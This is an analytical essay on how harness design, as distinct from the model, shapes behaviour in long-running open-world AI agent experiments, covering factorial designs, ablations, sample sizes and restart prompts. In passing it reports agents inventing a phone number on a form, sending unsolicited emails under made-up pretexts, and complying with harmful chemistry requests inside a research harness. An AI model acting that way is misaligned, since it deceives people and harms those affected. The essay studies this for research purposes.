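# Minimal versus rich scaffolding in long-running open-world AI agent experiments

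## Models, harnesses and open-world experiments

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, browse the web, write files and send email. Researchers call that software the harness, or the scaffolding. It can be a hundred lines of code around a model and a command line, or a million-line product with its own memory, permission system and teams of further agents. Since 2025, companies, universities and non-profits have left such agents running for days or weeks on real and often loosely specified tasks, and some of the agents have done things that nobody planned for. These surprises may not come from the model alone. The harness determines most of what the model reads and everything it can act on, so the same model might have behaved differently in another harness. Researchers can test this by comparing minimal harnesses with rich ones.

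### What a model does

A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text. As *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes, the model predicts a probability distribution for the next token (a word or piece of a word), draws a token at random from it, adds that token to the input and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same input can produce different outputs. Using the model doesn't change its parameters, so the model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A harness can store notes outside the model, but they have no effect until the harness puts them back into the input.

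The context window also limits the size of the input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, defines it as the largest number of tokens the model can use in one call, including output. A few hundred actions and their results can fill the window, and a run of several days involves far more.

### The agent loop

A model cannot open a file. It can write a command that opens a file, and an ordinary program can pick that command out of the text and run it. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, get a working agent out of this idea in about 60 lines of Python. In outline:

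```
history = [system_prompt, goal]
while True:
    prompt = assemble(history)
    reply  = model(prompt)
    action = parse(reply)
    if action == "stop":
        break
    result = execute(action)
    history.append(reply)
    history.append(result)
```

Suppose the goal is to find out why a program crashes. On the first pass, the prompt contains the standing instructions and the goal, and the model returns a command that lists the files. The harness runs the command and adds the listing to the history. On the second pass, the model receives the instructions, the goal, its earlier reply and the listing, and returns a command that opens one of the files. The model retains nothing between passes, and can continue the task only because the harness sends the history again each time. Bolin notes that Codex deliberately keeps every request stateless in this way.

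Every part of a harness attaches somewhere in these ten lines. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, goes at the top. It can be one sentence, or the harness can build it from modules. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its prompt from a persona, stored memory, advice on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour and a set of skills.

The `assemble` function determines how much of the past the model sees. In the bare version, it passes on the whole history, which works until the context window is full. A richer harness replaces old material with a summary (compaction) or adds notes from earlier sessions. An instruction from day one therefore reaches the model on day three only if it is still in the system prompt, a summary, a note, or a file that the agent reopens.

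Planning needs little scaffolding. Codex gives the model a tool called `update_plan`, which the model calls like any other tool, and the text of the plan is added to the history. Other designs make a separate model call to write the plan before anything runs.

Tools and permissions belong to `execute`. The tools determine which actions are available, and a permission check can allow an action, refuse it or require a person's approval first. The model also receives permissions as text. Codex inserts a message near the start of the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for approval, so changing the permissions changes the model's input as well as what the agent can do.

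*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes failure handling among the things a harness determines. In Lieret and colleagues' tutorial, the harness appends the error message to the history and leaves the model to work out a response. A run may end when the model declares itself finished or when the harness cuts it off at a limit on steps or spending. An outer loop can also start the agent again. In Rodionov's experiments in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal whenever the agent handed back control before the task had ended.

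*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) concludes from a similar list that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. The claim about perception follows from the loop, since the model receives only what `assemble` gives it. But the claim about action is too strong, because the harness only limits the options, and the model's output in `reply = model(prompt)` still determines which one is taken.

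### From minimal to rich

*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops; without tools, it cannot affect anything; and without controls, nobody can tell whether it did what it reports. The context condition is doubtful because, read strictly, it would exclude a program that just lets the history grow, as the best-known minimal harness does. An evaluation harness is something else, a program that gives tasks to a finished agent and scores the results.

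mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness built by a team from Princeton and Stanford. According to the team's *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, its only tool is bash, and each step simply appends to its history. The team wanted to keep the focus on the model rather than the scaffold. For the same reason, SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, uses mini-SWE-agent in a separate ranking, where every model runs in the same bare loop so that differences between models are easier to see.

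A minimal harness is a loop with a short prompt and a few general tools. *Harness as a Language* (2026) sets explicit rules for this. The agent may use only the tools that its environment provides, and no outside logic may alter the loop, for instance by truncating the history. The rules allow monitoring, including step limits, budget control and warnings that the context window is filling up. These warnings can still influence the agent, since the model reads them and may act on them.

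A rich harness adds managed memory, planning steps, specialised tools, checks or further agents. A production-grade harness is a rich one that its makers maintain for people's daily work, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. These are points on a ladder with no sharp steps, and a single harness can stand on several rungs at once. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and compared them part by part. Five of the eleven show how uneven the parts can be:

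| Harness | Approximate code size | Tools | Isolation of commands | Further agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 5,000 lines in all | 1 | Docker and similar containers | No |
| Pi | 80,000–110,000 lines | 7 | None, by design | Through extensions |
| Claude Code | over 500,000 lines | 43 | Optional | Yes |
| OpenClaw | over 500,000 lines | more than 109 | None | Yes |
| Codex | 1.1 million lines | 25–30 | Built in, on three operating systems | Yes |

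OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging apps, has the most tools of the eleven harnesses but does not isolate the commands it runs. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent can run inside a container. Codex has an elaborate sandbox but, like Claude Code, no automatic check for an agent stuck in a loop, which several smaller harnesses do have. Describing an experiment's scaffolding as "rich" is therefore uninformative unless the description specifies which features the harness has.

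Barbaste and colleagues also found that the sophistication of the loop did not predict benchmark results. On standard coding problems, mini-SWE-agent's reported scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems, and most of the extra code in those systems handles safety, recovery, extensions and the user interface. That code may still affect behaviour in longer runs. A benchmark task may end before memory or recovery has much to do, but a week-long run uses both every day.

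Prompt wording alone can change what an agent tries. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to select training data over repeated rounds. With an open prompt, the agents mostly adjusted one kind of selection rule, even when they were given optional strategy guides and research papers. They moved on to new kinds of rule once they were required to cite, implement and adapt a published method in each round. The paper calls the open-prompt condition a "minimal scaffold", although several of its agents ran inside Claude Code or Codex. A baseline described as minimal may therefore already include a harness with half a million lines of code.

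### Open-world experiments

Most tests of AI systems fix the task and the scoring in advance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser kind of test with five features: a real setting with live services or users, work that would take a person days or weeks, only one or a few tasks, permission for humans to help with incidental obstacles, and close reading of the logs instead of a single score. No single feature is decisive, so a test in which a model plays Pokémon for weeks in a sealed emulator can qualify on the other features even though it lacks a real setting.

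They focus on what agents can do. For studying behaviour, the openness itself matters most, so an open-world experiment is a long run with a loose goal or none, in which the designers have not fixed the possible actions and outcomes beforehand. The AI Village is a long-lived example. Its agents have pursued changing goals as a group every weekday since April 2025 (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). No agreed number of hours makes a run long, but a useful threshold is the point at which the history no longer fits into the context window, because from then on the model works from whatever the harness has kept.

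Untidy experiments like these are worth running because a test can only score what its author thought of. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that agents will solve complex tasks in ways their evaluators cannot fully anticipate, so somebody has to read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues' own trial supports this. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only that success. The logs showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. They also showed that, during the ten-day wait for approval, the agent handed the status checks to sub-agents and switched to shorter memory files without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. These savings relied on features OpenClaw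 provided. In a harness without sub-agents or memory files, the same model would have had to find another way to save money, or might not have tried.

Open-world experiments provide weak evidence about causes. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the runs are hard to reproduce, that the live internet keeps changing, and that with so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

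### An email on day three

Consider an invented case. A research group gives an agent a computer, an email account and one instruction: make a small free mapping program better known. For two days the agent tidies the documentation. On the third it writes to a retired cartographer whose address it found on a university page, and thanks her for an earlier exchange that never took place. Nobody told the agent to contact strangers, and nobody told it not to. (The case is not far-fetched. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in the AI Village attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.)

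One explanation is that the model itself tends to write to strangers and invent a pretext for doing so when it has a goal that publicity would serve and a way to send messages, whatever software surrounds it. If so, anyone who builds a product on the same model and connects it to email should expect similar messages, and the remedy is to retrain the model or add a check before every outgoing message.

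But the email may be a harness artifact, a behaviour that disappears when the harness changes and the model stays the same. Perhaps the agent noted on day one that it should look for cartographers to contact, and the harness's summary shortened this to "cartographers contacted". On day three the model had only the summary, so it wrote a follow-up. With a better summary, it would not have sent the email. Other deployments of the model are then unlikely to have this fault unless their memory works the same way, but a different model in the same harness might well make the same mistake. Reporting the email as a trait of the model would therefore warn people who use the model in other harnesses, when the warning should go to people who use this harness.

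The cause may instead be an interaction, in which the effect of a harness part depends on the model or on the other parts present. This model writes the follow-up when given the garbled summary, while another model checks the sent-mail folder first and finds nothing there. Neither writes to anyone when given an accurate summary. If so, a clean record in one harness is poor evidence about the next, and each new pairing of model and harness needs its own test. Rodionov's results show a real pattern of this kind. Practice mazes before the main one lowered the scores of agents built on GPT-5.5 at both effort settings tested, but raised those of agents built on GPT-5.6-sol at one of its two settings.

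The harness changes that best help tell these explanations apart leave the action possible and alter something else, such as the summary or the wording of the goal. Removing the email account proves very little, because the emails would stop whatever the model's tendencies. Experimenters also need to compare how often the behaviour occurs under each arrangement, since the model samples its tokens at random and a single email, or a single rerun without one, could be luck. They can do this most fully with a factorial design, which runs every model in every harness.

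A single run can suggest why the agent invented the phone number but cannot confirm it. The agent was able to ask for help, since it had done so when it could not find some login details. But Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. If so, the prompt, which is part of the harness, was at least a contributing cause. Repeated runs with and without that sentence in the prompt would have tested this, but Kapoor and colleagues carried the task through to submission only once.

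## Separating the model's effect from the harness's

The smallest factorial design crosses two models with two harnesses. Suppose the research group with the mapping program repeats its experiment many times in all four combinations, and counts the runs in which the agent writes to a stranger about an exchange that never took place. The invented results are:

| | Bare harness | Rich harness | Effect of the rich harness |
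|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A minus B | 0 | +30 points | |

The main effect of the harness is the average of its effects on the two models, here 15 points. The main effect of the model is also 15 points, because A exceeds B by nothing in the bare harness and by 30 points in the rich one. The interaction is the difference between the two harness effects:

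(40 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 30 points

Model A in the rich harness writes these emails in 40% of runs, and the other three agents do so in 10%. The rich harness therefore raises the rate by 30 points for model A and has no effect on model B, so the 15-point average describes neither model. Model A is more prone to writing the emails than model B only in the rich harness. If the interaction were zero, the harness would add the same number of points to either model, and the group could say how much of the difference between any two agents came from the model and how much from the harness. It can't do that here because the harness's effect depends on the model.

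The group would have attributed the difference to the model if it had tested both models only in the rich harness, and to the harness if it had tested only model A. It could not have detected the mistake from either half of the data alone.

Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. If a harness raises some behaviour from 1% to 4% in one model and from 10% to 40% in another, the effects are 3 and 30 percentage points, which is a large interaction. But the harness quadruples both rates, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Statisticians often use a third scale, log odds, which may give a third answer. If a paper reports the rate for every combination of model and harness, readers can check all three scales.

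### How much is the model and how much the harness?

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench, to split the variance in coding ability (the spread between runs) into shares associated with the model, the harness and the particular pairing of the two. Over all the runs, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, and for those the data can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses did cross, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though the model's share could lie anywhere from 54% to 93%.

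Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite view in *ClawsBench*. They gave agents office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. Two additions to the OpenClaw harness raised the success rate of each of six models by 39 to 63 percentage points. With both additions in place, the success rates of the top five models spanned only 10 points.

Both results can be right, because the share of variance explained by the model or the harness depends on which ones are sampled. Bulut's runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, so the models differ enormously, while nearly all the harnesses were built for this one task. Li and colleagues compared models of roughly one generation, and their barest condition left agents without instructions for the services they had to use. A figure like 81% describes the agents sampled and won't carry over to a week-long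 run with two recent models and a home-made memory system.

Interactions between model and harness can still matter when the pairing explains only a small share of the variation in results. In Bulut's data, a harness from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53%) and GPT-4o one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses).

Averages can hide even more when the effects have opposite signs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, each with a direct call and with three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, but one harness had large effects on individual models. It splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the answers. On questions that test whether a model just agrees with the user, this harness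 lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to a gain of one point. The questions were short and multiple-choice, unlike the tasks in an open-world run, but averaging over models would cancel opposite effects there in the same way.

Experimenters also can't reliably predict which models will be more sensitive to the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison on questions for general-purpose assistants, preregistered the prediction that weaker models would be. The harness's effect did depend on the model, but Claude Opus gained more from two of the richer harnesses than most of the other models did.

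### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

A rich harness has many parts, and the usual way to find which one is responsible for an effect is to remove each in turn and put it back before removing the next. Five parts need only six configurations, the full harness plus one for each removed part. But each removal measures what a part does when all the others are present, and its effect may be different when some of them are missing.

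Take two parts of the mapping agent's harness, a summary that garbles old plans and a notes file with the same mistake in it. If either is enough to set off the email, removing one changes nothing, because the other still does the work. Now suppose instead that the email needs two things together, the garbled summary and a daily reminder to follow up on open contacts. Removing either one then stops the extra emails, so the ablation charges each part with the whole increase. Adding parts to a bare harness goes wrong in the opposite cases:

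| Invented case | Neither part | One part | Both parts | Removing one from the full harness | Adding one to the bare harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 10% | 40% | 40% | No change | +30 points |
| Both parts are needed | 10% | 10% | 40% | −30 points | No change |

In the first case, removing either part alone appears to have no effect, even though the two together produce the whole effect. In the second, the drops from the two removals add up to 60 points, even though the result for the emails rose by only 30.

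Li and colleagues' experiment contains a real example close to the first case. One of their two additions was a set of "skills", files that document the commands for each service. The other was a "meta prompt" of ten rules, five about safety and five about carrying out tasks thoroughly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, they ran all four combinations:

| | Neither | Skills only | Meta prompt only | Both |
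|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8% | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Safety tests with a harmful action | 4% | 18% | 14% | 10% |

Removing either part from the full harness moves completion from 58% to 62% or 55%, so someone who ran only that test might conclude that neither part matters. But adding either part to the bare harness raises completion by 47 or 54 points. The interaction is 58 − 55 − 62 + 8 = −51 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining tasks were too hard for a second part to help much. The parts also overlap, since the meta prompt names some of the commands that the skills explain.

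The second row is more relevant to surprising behaviour. A prompt containing five safety rules raised the rate of harmful actions from 4% to 14% when added to the bare agent, but lowered it from 18% to 10% when added to the agent that already had skills. These estimates are imprecise, but Li and colleagues found statistically clear interactions of the same kind in two other pairings of model and harness. The likely reason is that the bare agents could hardly do anything. Across the six models, between 39% and 65% of bare runs ended within three steps, and an agent that can't work out how to send an email won't leak anything by email. Any component that helps an agent act can raise the rate of every behaviour that requires acting, whatever else it does.

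Removing parts of a complete production harness may not show which part causes its effect. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to GPT-5.5 alone and to the same model inside STELLA, a harness for biomedical research. In one of their four test conditions, the model alone complied with 2% of the requests and the complete agent with 54%. In the other three, STELLA changed the rate by at most two percentage points. They then switched off parts of STELLA. The agent complied with 52% of the requests without its external tools and 56% without its memory, each a difference of only one request from the complete agent.

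So the harness made a very large difference, and neither tools nor memory seems to account for it. The cause may be a part that nobody removed, such as the standing instructions or the way STELLA chains several calls together. It's also possible that either tools or memory is enough without the other, as in the first invented case. A run without both would have tested that, but the paper doesn't report one. Lee and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and don't claim to have found the responsible part. They also point out that the removals weren't clean, since STELLA kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce its final response, when the external tools were off. Removing one part of a tightly connected harness often means rewriting the instructions around it too, so two things change at once.

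Building up from a bare harness has a similar problem, because researchers tend to add several components at once. When Kang and colleagues required agents to adapt published methods, the share of rounds with a new kind of selection rule rose from 27% to 67%. But the same step also added structured record-keeping, rotation between categories of method and other procedural rules, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the increase.

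### All 32 combinations of five parts

Running every combination avoids both problems. Five parts that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 harnesses, and each further part doubles the number. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did this with five parts: an instruction to plan, a set of tools, a working memory, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt for the model to evaluate its own work after each step ("reflection"). The tasks were 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Liu also tested Llama 3.1 70B, two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, though Haiku with only eight of the combinations.

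In each of the six pairings of model and benchmark that Liu lists, some smaller set of parts did at least as well as all five. On HotpotQA, the small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five, averaged over ten repetitions (the score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer). On GSM8K, it solved 43% of the problems with tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five parts. Removing only the planning instruction brought the result back up to 42%, so planning accounted for most of the loss.

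Liu calls this cross-component interference, and it seems to fade as models improve. On HotpotQA, the best smaller set of components beat the full harness by 32% for the 8B model, 19% for the 70B model, and less than 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 70B result comes from a single repetition and could be chance. Today's strongest models are much more capable than these, so such prompt blocks may barely affect them. The tasks also stopped after four steps, so memory and planning had little chance to help.

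The full table shows that adding a component and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about its effect, and that such a conflict can easily arise by chance. In the first sweep, adding memory to the bare agent raised its HotpotQA score from 0.047 to 0.075, so memory seemed to help. Removing memory from the full harness also raised the score, from 0.210 to 0.254, so memory seemed to hurt. When Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times, the full harness averaged 0.177 and the harness without memory averaged 0.170, so memory no longer seemed to hurt.

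A reversal in the effect of step-by-step reasoning held up a little better over ten repetitions. Adding it to tools alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.215, while adding it to tools and reflection raised the score from 0.193 to 0.220. Both changes had been more than twice as large in the first sweep. On GSM8K, the agent scores 22% with tools alone, 33% with reflection added, and 43%, the best result, when step-by-step reasoning is added after that. These scores, from Liu's own paper, contradict its claim that a developer who added parts one at a time would get stuck at tools alone.

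A formula that adds up a fixed effect for each part, with no interactions, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. This is weak evidence that testing one part at a time would have been enough, because the presence or absence of tools explains about 86% by itself, going by the published scores. That is partly because the tools block also contains the instruction for submitting an answer, so agents without it were bound to do badly. Almost any formula that includes such a large effect will fit well, so we can't tell much from the fit about how the other four parts affect each other.

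### Too few runs

Liu could repeat 100 short questions ten times, but experiments with long runs can rarely repeat their trials that often. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents play Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a typical run takes about 80 minutes and hundreds of decisions. Their harness builds each prompt from separate layers that they can switch on and off. The agent won 3 out of 10 games with the barest setup and 6 out of 10 with a library of strategy guides.

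The doubled win rate is weak evidence that the arrangement matters. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the arrangement made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such experiments. The 95% intervals for the two win rates run from 11% to 60% and from 31% to 83%. Pooling the arrangements gives 7 wins in 20 games without guides and 18 in 30 with them, which lowers the p-value to about 0.15. The barest arrangement also used a plainer prompt, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the guides. With the full prompt, the agent won 4 games without guides and 6 with them, which is even weaker evidence.

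The guides may still be useful. The data are consistent with anything from a modest harm to a gain of 60 points, and Cheng and colleagues call the result directional. They would have needed about 40 games in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 30% and 60%.

Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences because the estimate combines the noise of four cells instead of two. In the invented table at the start of this section, finding the 30-point interaction with the same 80% chance takes about 45 runs per cell, or 180 in all. If each run lasts three days, that is 540 days of agent time. Cheng and colleagues' results hint at an interaction, but with only five games per cell. They gave two other models memory and guides derived from games played by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's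 fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any games.

It's tempting to get a larger sample by counting steps instead of runs. A three-day run may contain a thousand actions. But they aren't a thousand independent trials, because a mistaken note from the first morning can influence everything after it. If the agent sends twelve odd emails in one run and none in the other nine, the useful count is one run in ten. (Experimenters can get more out of a single run by replaying it many times from a saved state, though this only measures what happens from that state on.)

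### Behaviours that occur rarely

The surprising behaviours that people most want to explain may occur in only a few runs in a hundred. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% behaviour and ten runs, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A group that doesn't see the behaviour in ten runs with a second harness will therefore often conclude that it was an artifact of the first harness, even though its rate hasn't changed.

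The same formula gives an upper limit on a behaviour's rate when the behaviour never appears in n runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples above 30. No cases in 100 runs means the rate is probably below 3%. The approximation is a bit rough for ten runs, where the exact limit is 26%, so ten runs without a case are compatible with a behaviour that occurs one time in four.

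Strong claims of safety need far more runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents operate networks, plans for a few hundred runs in every cell to show that a rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the number at 299 trials for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system whose true rate is 1%. That many trials is easy with single prompts, but with three-day runs it takes about 900 days of agent time for each combination of model and harness.

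Comparing two harnesses is harder still. If a behaviour never appears in ten runs of one harness, it has to appear in at least five of ten runs of the other for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold on Fisher's exact test. A group that has just found its first strange email, in one of ten runs, has a result that fits any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce a behaviour in response to each of many inputs, then extrapolates from the highest estimates to inputs nobody has tried. This shortcut works for a model that answers one prompt at a time, but in a run of several days, the agent's earlier actions produce most of the later inputs, so there is no ready-made collection to sample.

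A count of zero also depends on how carefully anyone looked and for how long. The guide to adverse effects tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the patients were followed. For agents, this means asking who read the logs and when the runs ended. An experimenter who searches only for emails to strangers will miss phone calls to them, and a two-day run will miss anything that would first happen on day three.

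## Prompts and restart loops

Even an agent without a task receives a system prompt that describes its situation. Because a model stops after each reply, the harness also has to send a message to restart it. In a run of several days, the model may receive the same restart message hundreds of times. An agent that does something nobody requested during the run may therefore still be responding to what the experimenters wrote beforehand.

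### Agents told that they have no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built a harness to find out what agents do without an assignment. In each cycle, the model can call tools until it writes a final response. The harness then passes this response through a "reflection and plan" template and feeds the result into the next cycle. The agent can store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replies but never writes first. It can't browse the web or run code.

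The system prompt contains the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and each final response as a private note to itself. Because the prompt includes the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore", an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying it.

Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project. One o3 agent reviewed what it knew about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm with a repelling "negative pheromone", wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs in it. Others experimented on themselves, like the Gemini agent that predicted its next action, got it wrong and analysed the failure. The rest philosophised about their own nature. An Opus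 agent began with the Ship of Theseus and went on to theories of consciousness.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

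In all three of their runs, GPT-5 and o3 took up projects and Opus 4.1 philosophised. All the models had the same prompt, loop and tools, so the difference must come mostly from the models, although Szeider also gave them different sampling settings and reply length limits. Szeider calls the consistent models deterministic, which is too strong a claim to base on three runs each. A model that philosophised in only 40% of runs would still do so three times in a row about 6% of the time. The runs also used a very low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), which tends to make repeated runs more alike, though Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time even at a temperature of zero.

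The harness's contribution is harder to see because the harness was the same in every run. Szeider writes that agents produced self-referential text "without any prompting or engineering toward this goal", but the prompt is mostly about the agent, including its autonomy, cycles, memories and notes to itself. The agent had no files or web pages to look at instead, so its own situation was the most readily available subject, and it chose that subject in 11 of the 18 runs.

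The operator's replies added to this. When the Gemini agent asked what it was for, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. The agent then picked "emergence" as its first topic and spent the rest of the run applying the idea to itself. The three models that never took up a project also wrote to the operator most often, so the operator had more influence on what they read. None of this explains why GPT-5 and o3 wrote about other things after reading the same prompt. The most likely explanation is that the prompt makes the agent's own nature an obvious topic, and the model determines whether the agent pursues it. Running the same models with a prompt about something else, such as a shelf of unread papers, would test this.

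In Szeider's study, the harness supplied both the loop and a template for reflecting and planning at every turn, so all 18 agents would have shown this structure even if no model had any tendency towards it. Szeider's conclusion that there was a "spontaneous emergence of structured reflection-planning loops across all agents", and that such loops may be fundamental to keeping an agent coherent, is therefore wrong as stated. The agents also varied greatly in how closely they followed the template. Sonnet 4 wrote about 36,000 characters of structured reflection per run and o3 only about 500, yet o3 carried out long projects. Testing whether agents reflect and plan of their own accord would require removing the template and restarting them with a neutral message.

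Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. Only the lack of requests is informative, and only mildly, because the agents could only write notes and messages, which let them ask the operator for capabilities but gave them no means of persisting.

A further experiment separated the effect of the model from that of the text it reads. After the tenth cycle, Szeider had each of the six models take over each of the 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (on a par with a human's). The harness presented each history as the model's own past, even when another model had produced it. Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Sonnet 4's, while GPT-5 went only from 1.0 to 3.7. Each average covers only three histories, but Grok's jump is large enough to show that what an agent writes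 about itself late in a run can depend heavily on the text already in its history.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a body, whereas Szeider's agents could do little except write. They placed 13 agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, alone on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island has hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent, called Eko in the prompt, receives a text description of its surroundings and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It has no score or assigned goal.

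The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes and laid out drawings on the ground. Several discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behavior meets classical criteria for play, because the agents made up rules, repeated activities with variations, engaged in make-believe and were not strongly attached to their goals.

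Much of the harness existed to keep the agents from stopping. Each session opened with the prompt "Begin". Claude Code normally finishes its turn and waits for a user, so whenever that happened, the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, it wiped the conversation and restored the island to its original state, leaving only the files in the agent's workspace. Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update its memory files.

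Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly reset because, even with compaction, Claude Code's own way of handling long sessions, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The 30 hours of varied activity show what this model does when a harness restarts it every hour with a clean history and a fresh island. In a single unbroken session, it might have idled for much of the time, and an observer might have concluded that agents left alone lose interest. Even with the resets, some agents took breaks during which they answered message after message with a single full stop.

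The resets probably affected what the agents did as well as how much they did. One agent drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it read the list of what it had already built and chose a shape that wasn't on it. Cloos and colleagues cite this as repetition with variation, a sign of play. But the harness had cleared away the previous figure and kept the note about it, which made drawing a different one an easy next step. The resets also prompted one agent's farewell walk through a field of scattered blocks, which it knew would be gone within minutes. Varying the interval between resets, or not resetting the island at all, would show how much these habits depend on the hourly schedule.

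### Removing the persona

The main runs also included a file called `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's character with lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and "You love exploring and learning new things." The agent reads this file every hour, which would probably encourage it to explore.

Cloos and colleagues tested that explanation by running five more agents in Claude Code without the persona file and cutting their own additions to the system prompt to little more than the workspace's location and directions for reaching the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence against the simplest sceptical account, that the agents built towers and drew pictures only because a file described them as curious.

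It doesn't show that the behaviour came from the model alone, because most of the harness stayed in place. The agents still received the automatic message to continue doing whatever they wanted, and the hourly resets continued. They also kept the templates for their memory files. The template for general knowledge has the agent separate what it has verified from what it suspects, and note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Filling in such a file gives the agent a reason to run experiments, which are among the activities that Cloos and colleagues found most striking.

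Five runs are also too few to detect anything but a drastic change. Eight of the 13 main agents climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. If none of the five agents without the persona had done so, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold. For an activity that seven of the 13 had taken up, the p-value would have been 0.10 even if none of the five had done it. The test would almost certainly not have detected a fall by half.

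The measure of activity range makes small differences even harder to see. A model read each agent's final notes and checked them against a list of 20 activities and techniques, such as building a pyramid or juggling. An agent that spent ten minutes on a tower gets the same mark as one that spent ten hours. The list came from watching recordings of Eko agents, so it suits the activities that had already turned up, and anything new goes under "Other". Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list limits the diversity they can detect. The persona may also have affected things that a list of activities doesn't cover, such as the swearing and jokes it encourages, or how often agents turned their activities into a story.

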